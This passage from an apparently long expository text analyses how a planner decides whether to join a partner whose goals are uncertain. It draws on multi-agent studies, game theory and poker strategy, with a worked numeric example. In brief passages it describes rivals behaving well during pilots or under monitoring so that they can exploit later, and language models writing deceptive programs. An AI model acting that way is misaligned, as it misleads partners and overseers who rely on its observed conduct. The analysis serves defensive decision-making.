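The comparison most relevant to goal inference is between GRILL and GRILL-M, which adds a model that predicts the partner's actions. In the foraging task with the usual clear cue, the model raised average returns by only 5.5 per cent. The gain was 95.2 per cent with a noise variance of 1, at which rounding would misread about 31 per cent of the numbers, and 142.6 per cent without any cue. A model of the partner therefore helps most when the agent has little other evidence about what the partner wants. These gains are relative to GRILL under the same conditions, so they don't show how much of the loss from a bad cue the model recovered. GRILL-M also learns to predict actions and, unlike inverse planning, doesn't produce a probability for each goal.

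The experiments had two agents, and each could see the whole grid. The partner could not deceive the agent, because its cue was noisy but not biased, unlike the saboteurs' public statements in the Werewolf study. A partner with different goals was unhelpful but gained nothing from the agent's failure, so the worst result of trusting it was wasted effort.

### When partners share a goal and still fail

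A joint plan can fail even if nobody doubts the goal. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 language models in *The Collaboration Gap*. Two agents had to find their way through a 6-by-6 maze. Each had a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns. Both were told that they were working together to reach the exit.

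Each model worked with a copy of itself in 100 runs. Another language model extracted the agreed route from the conversation. If the shortest route from start to exit has *a* steps, and the pair's last valid position is *b* steps from the exit, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. For example, a pair that stops two steps from the exit of an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

To measure how much collaboration itself lowers performance, Davidson and colleagues also had each model solve mazes alone, once with a full map and once with both partial maps. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with two partial maps. Nearly all the models did worse when working with a copy of themselves, though by very different amounts.

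| Model, paired with its own copy | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already had almost no trouble. GPT-5's few failures came from the program that checked the routes. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's did too, because its two copies sometimes split up to explore, which the program could not handle.

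Many of the other failures seem to come from poor communication. In one conversation, an agent used (1,2) to mean row 1, column 2, and its partner read it as column 1, row 2. Neither noticed, because the start and the exit were at (1,1) and (5,5), which look the same either way. The first message could make a large difference. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 usually began by defining a coordinate system and asking for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map's symbols meant. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of a pair of weaker models that then continued without it.

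Among 53 pairings, those that put more effort into establishing a shared understanding of the maze scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. That correlation could partly reflect stronger models being better at everything, but the link remained when Davidson and colleagues accounted for differences in strength between models.

These results matter for a planner that tries to infer a partner's goal from whether their joint work succeeds. Suppose its credence in a shared goal is 0.8, and a rival would make any small trial job fail. If pairs that share the goal succeed 97 per cent of the time, as two copies of GPT-5 do, a single failure should lower the credence to 0.11. At the success rate of two copies of o3, it should fall to 0.58, and at GPT-4.1's rate, only to 0.75, which is still above the threshold for joining. A planner that overestimates how well it works with others will therefore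 be too quick to treat a failure as evidence that its partner is a rival.

But a partner's good intentions may not be enough to make joining worthwhile. Suppose failed work with a well-meaning partner yields 0 instead of 10. If such a pair succeeds with probability *s*, joining at a credence of 0.8 is worth

0.8 × 10*s* − 0.2 × 20 = 8*s* − 4.

This exceeds the 2 from working alone only if *s* is above 0.75. At o3's success rate, the planner should therefore work alone.

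### Inferring what a partner is doing

An agent may know its partner's goal but not what the partner is currently doing to achieve it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues studied this in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), using a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. All the agents earned a common reward for the dishes they delivered. The 12 possible partners were trained to favour different jobs, such as chopping, washing or fetching rice, and could switch jobs at any time.

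The agent keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing and updates it by inverse planning. It doesn't know how the partner carries out a job, so it assumes the partner would do it as the agent itself would. A language model uses the probabilities to choose the agent's own job. The agent continues with that job unless its previous estimate was stable and confident and the partner does something very unlikely under it. The agent then stops and gets a new plan from the language model. It has to check for surprise before it updates its probabilities, because the new estimate may explain the partner's action well.

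Goel and colleagues compared the new agent with ProAgent, an earlier system that also plans with a language model. In the most open kitchen, the new agent identified the partner's job correctly 79 per cent of the time and ProAgent 78 per cent. The agents differed in how they used this knowledge. When ProAgent was right about the partner, it still chose or continued an unsuitable job 41 per cent of the time, for example by doing the same job as the partner. The new agent did so 20 per cent of the time. The figures were 38 per cent for ProAgent and 28 per cent for the new agent in a ring-shaped kitchen, and 47 and 42 per cent in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish alone.

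The effect on rewards was less even. In the open kitchen, the new agent earned about twice as much as ProAgent with partners who preferred plating and washing (1,533 against 732), but slightly less with partners who preferred chopping and filling pots (337 against 388). Agents trained by reinforcement learning did better than both in most settings. The new agent's clearest advantage was that it seldom had to replan. With the partners who preferred plating and washing, it replanned about twice per episode in the open kitchen, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned nearly the same reward.

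The surprise test works much like the condition for withdrawal that the charity's director wrote beside her assumption about the clinic. A planner could also use the surprise test to check an assumption about a partner's goal, as long as partners with different goals would behave differently.

### Inferring how far a partner thinks ahead

Partners can also fail because they reason about each other to the wrong depth. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed this with a game in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. Two players choose A or B at the same time in each of 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and none if they match. The players start with the same choice, and each can see what the other chose in the previous round.

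Suppose both players have just chosen A. A player of order 0 sees A and switches to B without considering what its partner will do next. A player of order 1 expects its partner to be of order 0 and to switch, so it stays with A. A player of order 2 expects its partner to be of order 1 and to stay, so it switches. The players will match again in every round if both switch or both stay, but their choices will differ from then on if only one switches.

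The language models behaved as this reasoning predicts. In 30 repetitions of each pairing, players whose orders were one apart scored the maximum of 75 points every time, and all other pairs scored 0. A partner who thought further ahead could therefore make the result worse, since a player of order 0 scored 75 with a partner of order 1 but 0 with a partner of order 2. In a narrow grid where one player had to step aside for the other, the well-matched pairs finished in seven or eight steps on average, and the others almost always reached the 30-step limit without finishing.

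Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. For each order from 0 to 2, it predicts the partner's next move and counts how often that prediction is wrong. One version always relies on the order with the fewest errors. It scored 70 or 75 with every partner of a fixed order, so it lost at most one round. The agent cannot tell players of orders 0 and 2 apart because they make the same moves in this game, but the same reply suits both.

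However, this version scored 0 with a copy of itself, since the two copies adjusted to each other in the same way at the same time. Another version chooses an order at random, and each error makes it less likely to choose that order again. It scored about 68 with a copy of itself, probably because the random choices kept the two copies from adjusting identically. Depth of reasoning also mattered less when the players had three options and the language models' choices were more random. In those games, pairs that had previously scored 0 averaged between about 40 and 66 points.

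The game shows how much harm reasoning to the wrong depth can do, even when the goal is certain. A planner that saw its partner choose badly round after round might suspect that the partner was a rival, even though it was trying as hard as it could to cooperate.

### Recognising a known team

Ribeiro and colleagues studied an agent that joins one of several teams it has worked with before, without knowing which. The teams hunted prey or collected food on a grid, and their strategies differed. For example, members of one team headed straight for the nearest target, while members of another took their teammates' positions into account. The task could also vary, but only in the side from which each member had to approach the target. The agent could see only the 5 by 5 cells around it and was not told what its teammates had done.

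The agent had learned a policy for each combination of team and task, and had recorded what it saw while working with each one. A neural network trained on these recordings estimated the probability of each combination, and the agent mixed its policies in proportion to these probabilities. By the end of the episodes, the network had identified every team and task correctly.

Ribeiro and colleagues scored the agent's speed on a scale where 0 matches an agent that moves at random and 1 matches the teammate it replaced. They called a score above 0.90 near-optimal. One version of the agent scored above 0.90 in 10 of 12 settings, and another did so in 11.

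An agent can be slow and still score well on this scale, however, because a random agent is much slower. When only the task was unknown in the larger hunting grid, the second version scored 0.89 even though it needed 59 steps on average, compared with the original team's 12. An agent trained in the same way but told the task in advance needed only 16. Not knowing the task made the hunt more than three times as long, even though the agent had met every possible task before. The experiments did not test teams or tasks outside the agent's list of possibilities.

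### Which uncertainty each experiment tests

| Experiment | Do the partners share a goal? | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* | Fully, partly or not at all | Which goals the partner shares |
| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | The rest of the map, and what the partner means |
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | Which job the partner is doing now |
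| Mu and colleagues | Yes | How deeply the partner reasons |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Yes | Which known team and task it has joined |

The last four experiments in effect fix *p*, the credence in a shared goal, at 1. An agent never has a reason to refuse a partner in them, so it could perform perfectly in all four and still join every rival it met elsewhere.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues make *p* uncertain, but with much lower stakes. In their reaching task, going to a corner is the better choice once the partner is more than 20 per cent likely to come, whereas the planner needs a credence of about 73 per cent. An agent that kept its habits from the reaching task would join the planner's project at a credence of 30 per cent, where joining is worth −11.

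## Plans that limit the harm of a wrong assumption

A planner that applies the right threshold will still sometimes join a rival. If it joins whenever its credence in a shared goal is 0.8, and its credences are accurate, it will lose 20 with one partner in five. It can reduce these losses by choosing more cautiously, learning more before it commits, or arranging the work so that a rival can do less damage.

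### Three decision rules

At a credence of 0.6, joining has an expected value of −2 and working alone is worth 2, so a planner that maximises expected value works alone. A planner that follows the worst-case rule, or maximin, compares only the worst result of each option, which is −20 for joining and 2 for working alone, so it also works alone. It would do the same at a credence of 0.99, because the rule doesn't depend on how likely the worst result is.

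Under minimax regret, a planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Joining a rival leaves a regret of 22, and turning down a partner who shares the goal leaves a regret of 8, so a planner that must pick one option outright works alone. It can lower its largest expected regret by choosing at random. If it joins with probability *q*, its expected regret is 8(1 − *q*) when the goal is shared and 22*q* when the partner is a rival. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 8/30 (about 27 per cent). The expected regret is then about 5.9 whatever the partner wants.

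The table shows what each rule yields on average if the planner's credence is accurate.

| Credence in a shared goal | Expected value | Worst case | Minimax regret, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −3.1 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The regret rule does badly in the top row because a planner that follows it is as likely to join an almost certain rival as an almost certain friend. Adding an option that the planner would reject can also change its choice between the other two. Suppose the planner could merge with the partner, which would yield 40 if the goal is shared and −100 if it is not. Without mixing, the greatest possible regret is now 30 for joining, 38 for working alone and 102 for merging. The planner therefore joins, although it would have worked alone if merging had been impossible. The rule makes most sense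 for a planner that has no useful credence about whether the goal is shared.

### Distrust, good will and credence

The best argument for assuming the worst is that a rival may have deliberately raised the planner's credence by copying helpful acts. The payoff of 2 from working alone doesn't depend on any estimate, so nobody can manipulate it. The worst case is also the realistic one when two players have exactly opposed interests, because an opponent who plays well then does as much harm as it can. Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium* that the worst-case strategy and the equilibrium strategy are the same in such games.

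In other games the worst-case rule can be far too cautious. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study a game in which each player chooses between a joint hunt and a safe solo one. In their formula, the credence needed to cooperate is (safe payoff − payoff for cooperating alone) / (payoff for mutual cooperation − payoff for cooperating alone). With the numbers from the running example, this is (2 + 20)/(10 + 20), or 22/30 as before. Two players who both assume the worst always hunt alone, so they get 2 each instead of 10, even if they share a goal and are nearly sure of it.

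A milder form of caution is to assign lower values to risky options. Ganguly and colleagues show that this also raises the threshold for cooperating. For example, if the planner subtracts half a standard deviation from the value of joining, it needs a credence of 0.89 to join. But the payoffs in the running example are utilities, so this adjustment would count the risk twice.

Assuming the worst gives no protection if a rival can do the same damage whatever the planner chooses. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) describes games in which the opponent has such a punishing move. If a rival could also reduce the planner to −20 when the planner worked alone, both options would have the same worst case and the rule would not favor either.

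The best argument for assuming good will is that a planner learns nothing about a partner's goal by working alone, so it may never discover that it trusted a partner too little, though it would discover that it trusted one too much. Suppose the planner expects two identical projects and would learn the partner's goal from the first. If its credence that the goal is shared is 0.6, joining the first project has an expected value of −2. It would then join the second only if the goal was shared and otherwise work alone, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The total is 4.8, compared with 4 for working alone twice.

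Assuming good will is a poor default when a rival can wait before causing harm. Suppose the second project is riskier, with a possible loss of 60, and rivals behave well in the first project to get into the second. Joining both then yields 20 with a partner who shares the goal and −50 with a rival, an average of −8.

A planner that follows its credence does better on average than either default, provided the credence is accurate. If it believes there is an 80% chance that a partner shares its goal, but only 60% of such partners do, it will average −2 from joining instead of the 4 it expected. To allow for such errors, Ganzfried proposes a "safe equilibrium" in which each opponent, with a chosen probability *ε*, tries to do as much harm as possible and otherwise pursues its own interests.

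He illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10. A driver who assumes the worst always swerves. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time, and a driver can keep to that strategy as long as *ε* is at most 0.1. Above 0.1, the other driver goes straight too often and swerving is always better.

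A planner can use the same idea to see how much error it can tolerate before its decision should change. Suppose its credence is 0.9, but it thinks there is a probability *ε* that its estimate is worthless and the partner is a rival. Joining remains the better choice as long as 0.9(1 − *ε*) exceeds 22/30, which holds for *ε* up to about 0.18. At a credence of 0.75, the margin is only about 0.02. The planner should normally follow its credence, but with so little margin it would be wise to work alone if the partner had controlled most of the evidence.

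### What verification is worth

Suppose a perfect test would reveal the partner's goal before the planner decides. At a credence of 0.6, the planner would join six times out of ten and work alone the other four, for an average of 6.8. Without the test it gets 2, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4.8 for the test, including any loss from delay.

| Credence in a shared goal | Best result without a test | Result with a perfect test | Value of the test |
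|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.73 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The test is most useful at the threshold, where the planner can't tell which option is better. When the planner is already fairly sure, the result will seldom change what it does, so the test is of little use.

An imperfect test can be worth much less. If an audit catches 58 per cent of rivals, the planner would join the partners who pass, about 77 in 100, and work alone otherwise. The average result is 3.1, so the audit is worth 1.1. An audit that catches 22 per cent is worth nothing here, because it would not change the planner's decision.

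The planner could instead work on limiting what a rival can do. At a credence of 0.6, reducing the possible loss from 20 to 2 raises the value of joining from −2 to 5.2, which is 3.2 more than working alone, even though the planner has learned nothing about the partner. Halving the loss to 10 gives no advantage over working alone, since both options are then worth 2.

### Pilots and stages

A pilot is a small trial project run before the main one. If partners who share the goal always cooperate in it, a pilot works like an audit. At a credence of 0.6 that a partner shares the goal, a successful pilot justifies joining the main project only if at least about 45 per cent of rivals would have defected in the pilot.

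Whether a rival defects in a pilot depends on what it expects to gain by waiting. Suppose it would gain 6 by exploiting the main project and 0.6 by exploiting a pilot a tenth of the size. It does better to behave well in the pilot unless it thinks it has less than a 10 per cent chance of being invited to the main project. A small pilot therefore exposes rivals who are impatient, careless or doubtful that anything will follow, but not patient ones. A pilot that offered a gain of 3 would tempt every rival who thought an invitation less than 50 per cent likely, but the planner could lose much more in the pilot.

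Dividing the whole project into stages can work even when every rival is patient. Suppose that in each of ten equal stages, the planner gains 1 if the partner cooperates, loses 2 if the partner defects, and gains 0.2 by working alone. After the first defection, the planner works alone. It does worst if the partner defects immediately, because it then loses 2 in the first stage and gains 0.2 in each of the other nine, for a total of −0.2. If a rival waits to defect, the planner gains 1 in each stage before the defection.

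At a credence of 0.6, joining on these terms is worth at least 5.9, and the threshold falls from 0.73 to about 0.22. The planner never risks much, so it doesn't need to discover the partner's goal.

This arrangement works only if the harm can be divided and the planner notices it quickly. If the planner needs three stages to notice a defection, the worst result is −4.6. Payments and deliveries are often easy to divide, but a secret is not, because a partner who has learned it can use all of it at once. If the last stage of a project hands over control of a bank account, most of the risk is in that stage. The charity's director could pay the clinic after each session and keep most of the vaccine stock until later, but if she then delivered the rest all at once, the earlier stages would not limit the loss of that stock.

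### Exploiting a model of the other player

Game-playing programs face a similar choice between relying on an estimate of another player and guarding against errors in it. A poker program that has studied an opponent can win more by exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but this makes its own play easier to exploit.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. Imagine facing a new version of a familiar program and expecting it to play 75 per cent of hands as the old one did. The method has three steps:

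1. Build a model of the opponent from past play.
2. Construct a modified game in which, with probability *p*, the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise it can play however it likes.
3. Find an equilibrium of the modified game and use one's own side of it.

If *p* is 0, this method produces an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1, it produces the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any *p* above 0, no strategy with an equally small worst-case loss earns more against the model.

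They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The table compares it with best responses to the same three programs. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750.

| Program modelled | Strategy | Result against that program | Average against the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
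| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60 | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | Best response | 1,048 | −318 |
| A80 | Restricted Nash response | 293 | 11 |

A near-equilibrium strategy won 36, 93 and 41 against the three programs. The restricted responses won between two and seven times as much, and on average they still came out slightly ahead against programs they were not designed to beat.

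The planner in the running example cannot get such a good trade-off. Compared with working alone, joining with probability 0.1 gains it 0.8 on average when the partner shares the goal and loses it 2.2 when the partner is a rival. Doubling the probability doubles both the gain and the loss. A poker program has more choice because its strategy covers a huge number of situations, so it can pick the exploits that expose it least. More options of this kind, such as joining only parts of the project, would help the planner.

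In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied how much a player can risk in a repeated game without falling below the result that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. Under one of their rules, as described by Damer and Gini, the player uses an equilibrium strategy until the opponent makes a mistake that increases the player's expected winnings, and then risks no more than it has gained from such mistakes. If the opponent's mistakes have been worth 3 so far, the player can try an exploit that would lose at most 3 on average. Gains from luck, such as a good card, don't count because they don't make later risks safer.

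Some opponents never give a player anything to risk. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time earns zero on average against everyone, including someone who always plays rock. A player who sticks to the rule can therefore never exploit that habit.

A more recent method checks the finished strategy before using it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that looks for statistically clear departures from equilibrium in its opponent's play and computes a restricted response to them. It then calculates the most it could expect to lose to a perfect opponent with that response, and uses the response only if this loss is within a set budget. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's gains but cannot raise its expected loss above the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the agent gained 6.2 times as much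 as one that waited until it had enough evidence to exploit its opponent fully. An agent that used the same estimates but mixed an equilibrium strategy with a best response had a possible loss of 13.6 times the budget.

### More players and mixed interests

In these poker games, the opponent's goal is known to be winning the program's money, and only the opponent's strategy is uncertain. When a planner has an unfamiliar partner, both the partner's goal and strategy are uncertain. The planner can still limit its own worst-case loss, because calculating that limit requires only its own payoffs.

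Damer and Gini use this fact in a method for two players whose interests partly agree. The agent assumes that the other player will follow a prediction with probability *w* and will otherwise choose whatever is best for itself. The agent then picks the strategy that does best on this assumption, among those whose worst result is at most *r* below what it could guarantee. In the running example, the guarantee is 2, so a planner with *r* = 2.2 could join with probability at most 0.1. The limit *r* holds even if the planner is wrong about the partner's goal, but *w* is harder to use, because working out what is best for the partner requires knowing what the partner wants.

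Ganzfried's safe equilibrium also extends restricted responses to such games and to games with more than two players. In this equilibrium, each opponent follows the model with probability *ε* and otherwise plays a best response.

A third player creates a further difficulty. In a simple example from Li and Huang's *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026), one player changes its plan in a way that takes 1 from a second player and gives 1 to a third. The first player's total stays the same, so it might think the change harmless, but the second player can now gain by doing something else. This cannot happen with two players whose interests are opposed, since whatever one loses the other gains.

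Li and Huang consider programs that start with a rough plan for the whole game and improve part of it during play. They measure a set of strategies by the most that any single player could gain by departing from it. They prove an upper limit on how much a revision can increase this maximum gain, and the program can calculate the limit before using the revision. In three-player versions of two small poker games, unchecked revisions increased the maximum gain noticeably in 80 per cent of cases in one game and 12 per cent in the other. A program that kept its old plan whenever the limit was too high made none of these harmful revisions, though it also rejected many harmless ones. The result is the first of its kind for three or more players acting independently, but it concerns revising a plan rather than exploiting a model, and it applies only when everyone's payoffs are known.

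### Rules that make the goal matter less

Sometimes the planner can control the partner's conduct without knowing its goal. Suppose a rival would gain 6 by exploiting the project. The planner could require a deposit, which the partner forfeits if an arbiter finds that it has harmed the work. If the arbiter detects half of such cases, a deposit of more than 12 makes harm unprofitable, so a rival either stays away or does the work properly. This requires an arbiter who can enforce the rule, and the planner must know an upper limit on what a rival could gain. No deposit would deter a partner willing to lose any amount to make the project fail.

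Economists call a set of rules a truthful mechanism if each participant does best by reporting its preferences honestly, whatever the others report. A standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the charity auctions a spare refrigerator that is worth 300 to the clinic. The table shows the clinic's gain for three possible bids.

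| Highest bid by anyone else | Clinic bids 200 | Clinic bids 300 | Clinic bids 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 250 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 350 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 300, which is what a refrigerator is worth to the clinic, is never worse than bidding another amount. The clinic's bid decides only whether it wins, and the price depends on the other bids. If it bids less, it may miss a refrigerator it could have bought for under 300, and if it bids more, it may pay more than the refrigerator is worth. The clinic therefore doesn't need to guess what the other bidders want, and the charity can find the bidder who values a refrigerator most without asking why anyone wants one.

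This works only if the charity follows the rules. If it saw the clinic's bid of 300 and invented a competing bid of 299, it would take nearly all of the clinic's gain. Bidders can also cheat, for example by agreeing that all but one of them will stay away.

The auction also depends on an assumption about goals, because bidding one's true value is best for bidders who care only about what they get and what they pay. A bidder who wanted the clinic to run out of money might bid 290 for a refrigerator it had no use for, to make the clinic pay more. The charity also learns only what the refrigerator is worth to each bidder. If it cares whether the winner will store vaccine or resell the refrigerator, it still has to find out what the winner wants.

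### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can sometimes offer a stronger guarantee, because one program can inspect another before acting. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, each player hands its decision to a program that can read the source code of the other player's program (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025).

Suppose two players play Row and Col's prisoner's dilemma once, and each gets 1 if both cooperate. Each player submits the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so both programs cooperate. If one player switched to a different program, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 0. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, however selfish either of them is.

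Comparing texts is a fragile test, since an extra space is enough to cause defection. A program called FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can search through enough proofs, even though the conditional promises of the charity and the clinic allowed both to do nothing. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, according to which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The theorem then implies that the statement is provable, so both FairBots cooperate.

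According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, these programs also let players who meet only once achieve any possible result that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Achieving that full range of results ordinarily requires repeated dealings.

All of this depends on each program reading the code that will actually run. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if both players can switch programs without detection, and neither chooses at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

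The reader also has to understand the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind and found deceptive programs as well as cooperative ones. A planner that used program equilibrium in the running example would need a partner whose code covered everything it might do in the project, since code that only committed the partner to joining would leave it free to sabotage the work afterwards. Few partners are simple enough for this. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read a short program, so for now an audit is more realistic.

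### The cost of distrust

Safeguards also slow down partners who mean well. Pierre Peigné and colleagues examined this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025). *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains the "multi-agent security tax" as an observed pattern in groups of AI agents, in which stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but also make the agents collaborate less efficiently and perform worse on their tasks.

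The running example shows when a safeguard is worth using even though it reduces the gain. Suppose monitoring reduces the possible loss from 20 to 5, but also reduces the gain from working with a good partner from 10 to 8. Joining is then worth 13*p* − 5 with monitoring and 30*p* − 20 without it.

| Credence in a shared goal | Work alone | Join with monitoring | Join without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
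| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −5.0 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 8.5 |

Monitoring is the best choice when the credence is between about 0.54 and 0.88. Below that range, the planner should work alone, and above it, the drawbacks of monitoring outweigh its benefits.

A planner that starts with monitoring may want to remove it as its trust in the other agent grows. But good conduct under monitoring may be no more informative than the clinic's five supervised sessions, and a planner that overlooks this could remove the monitoring that had restrained a rival.
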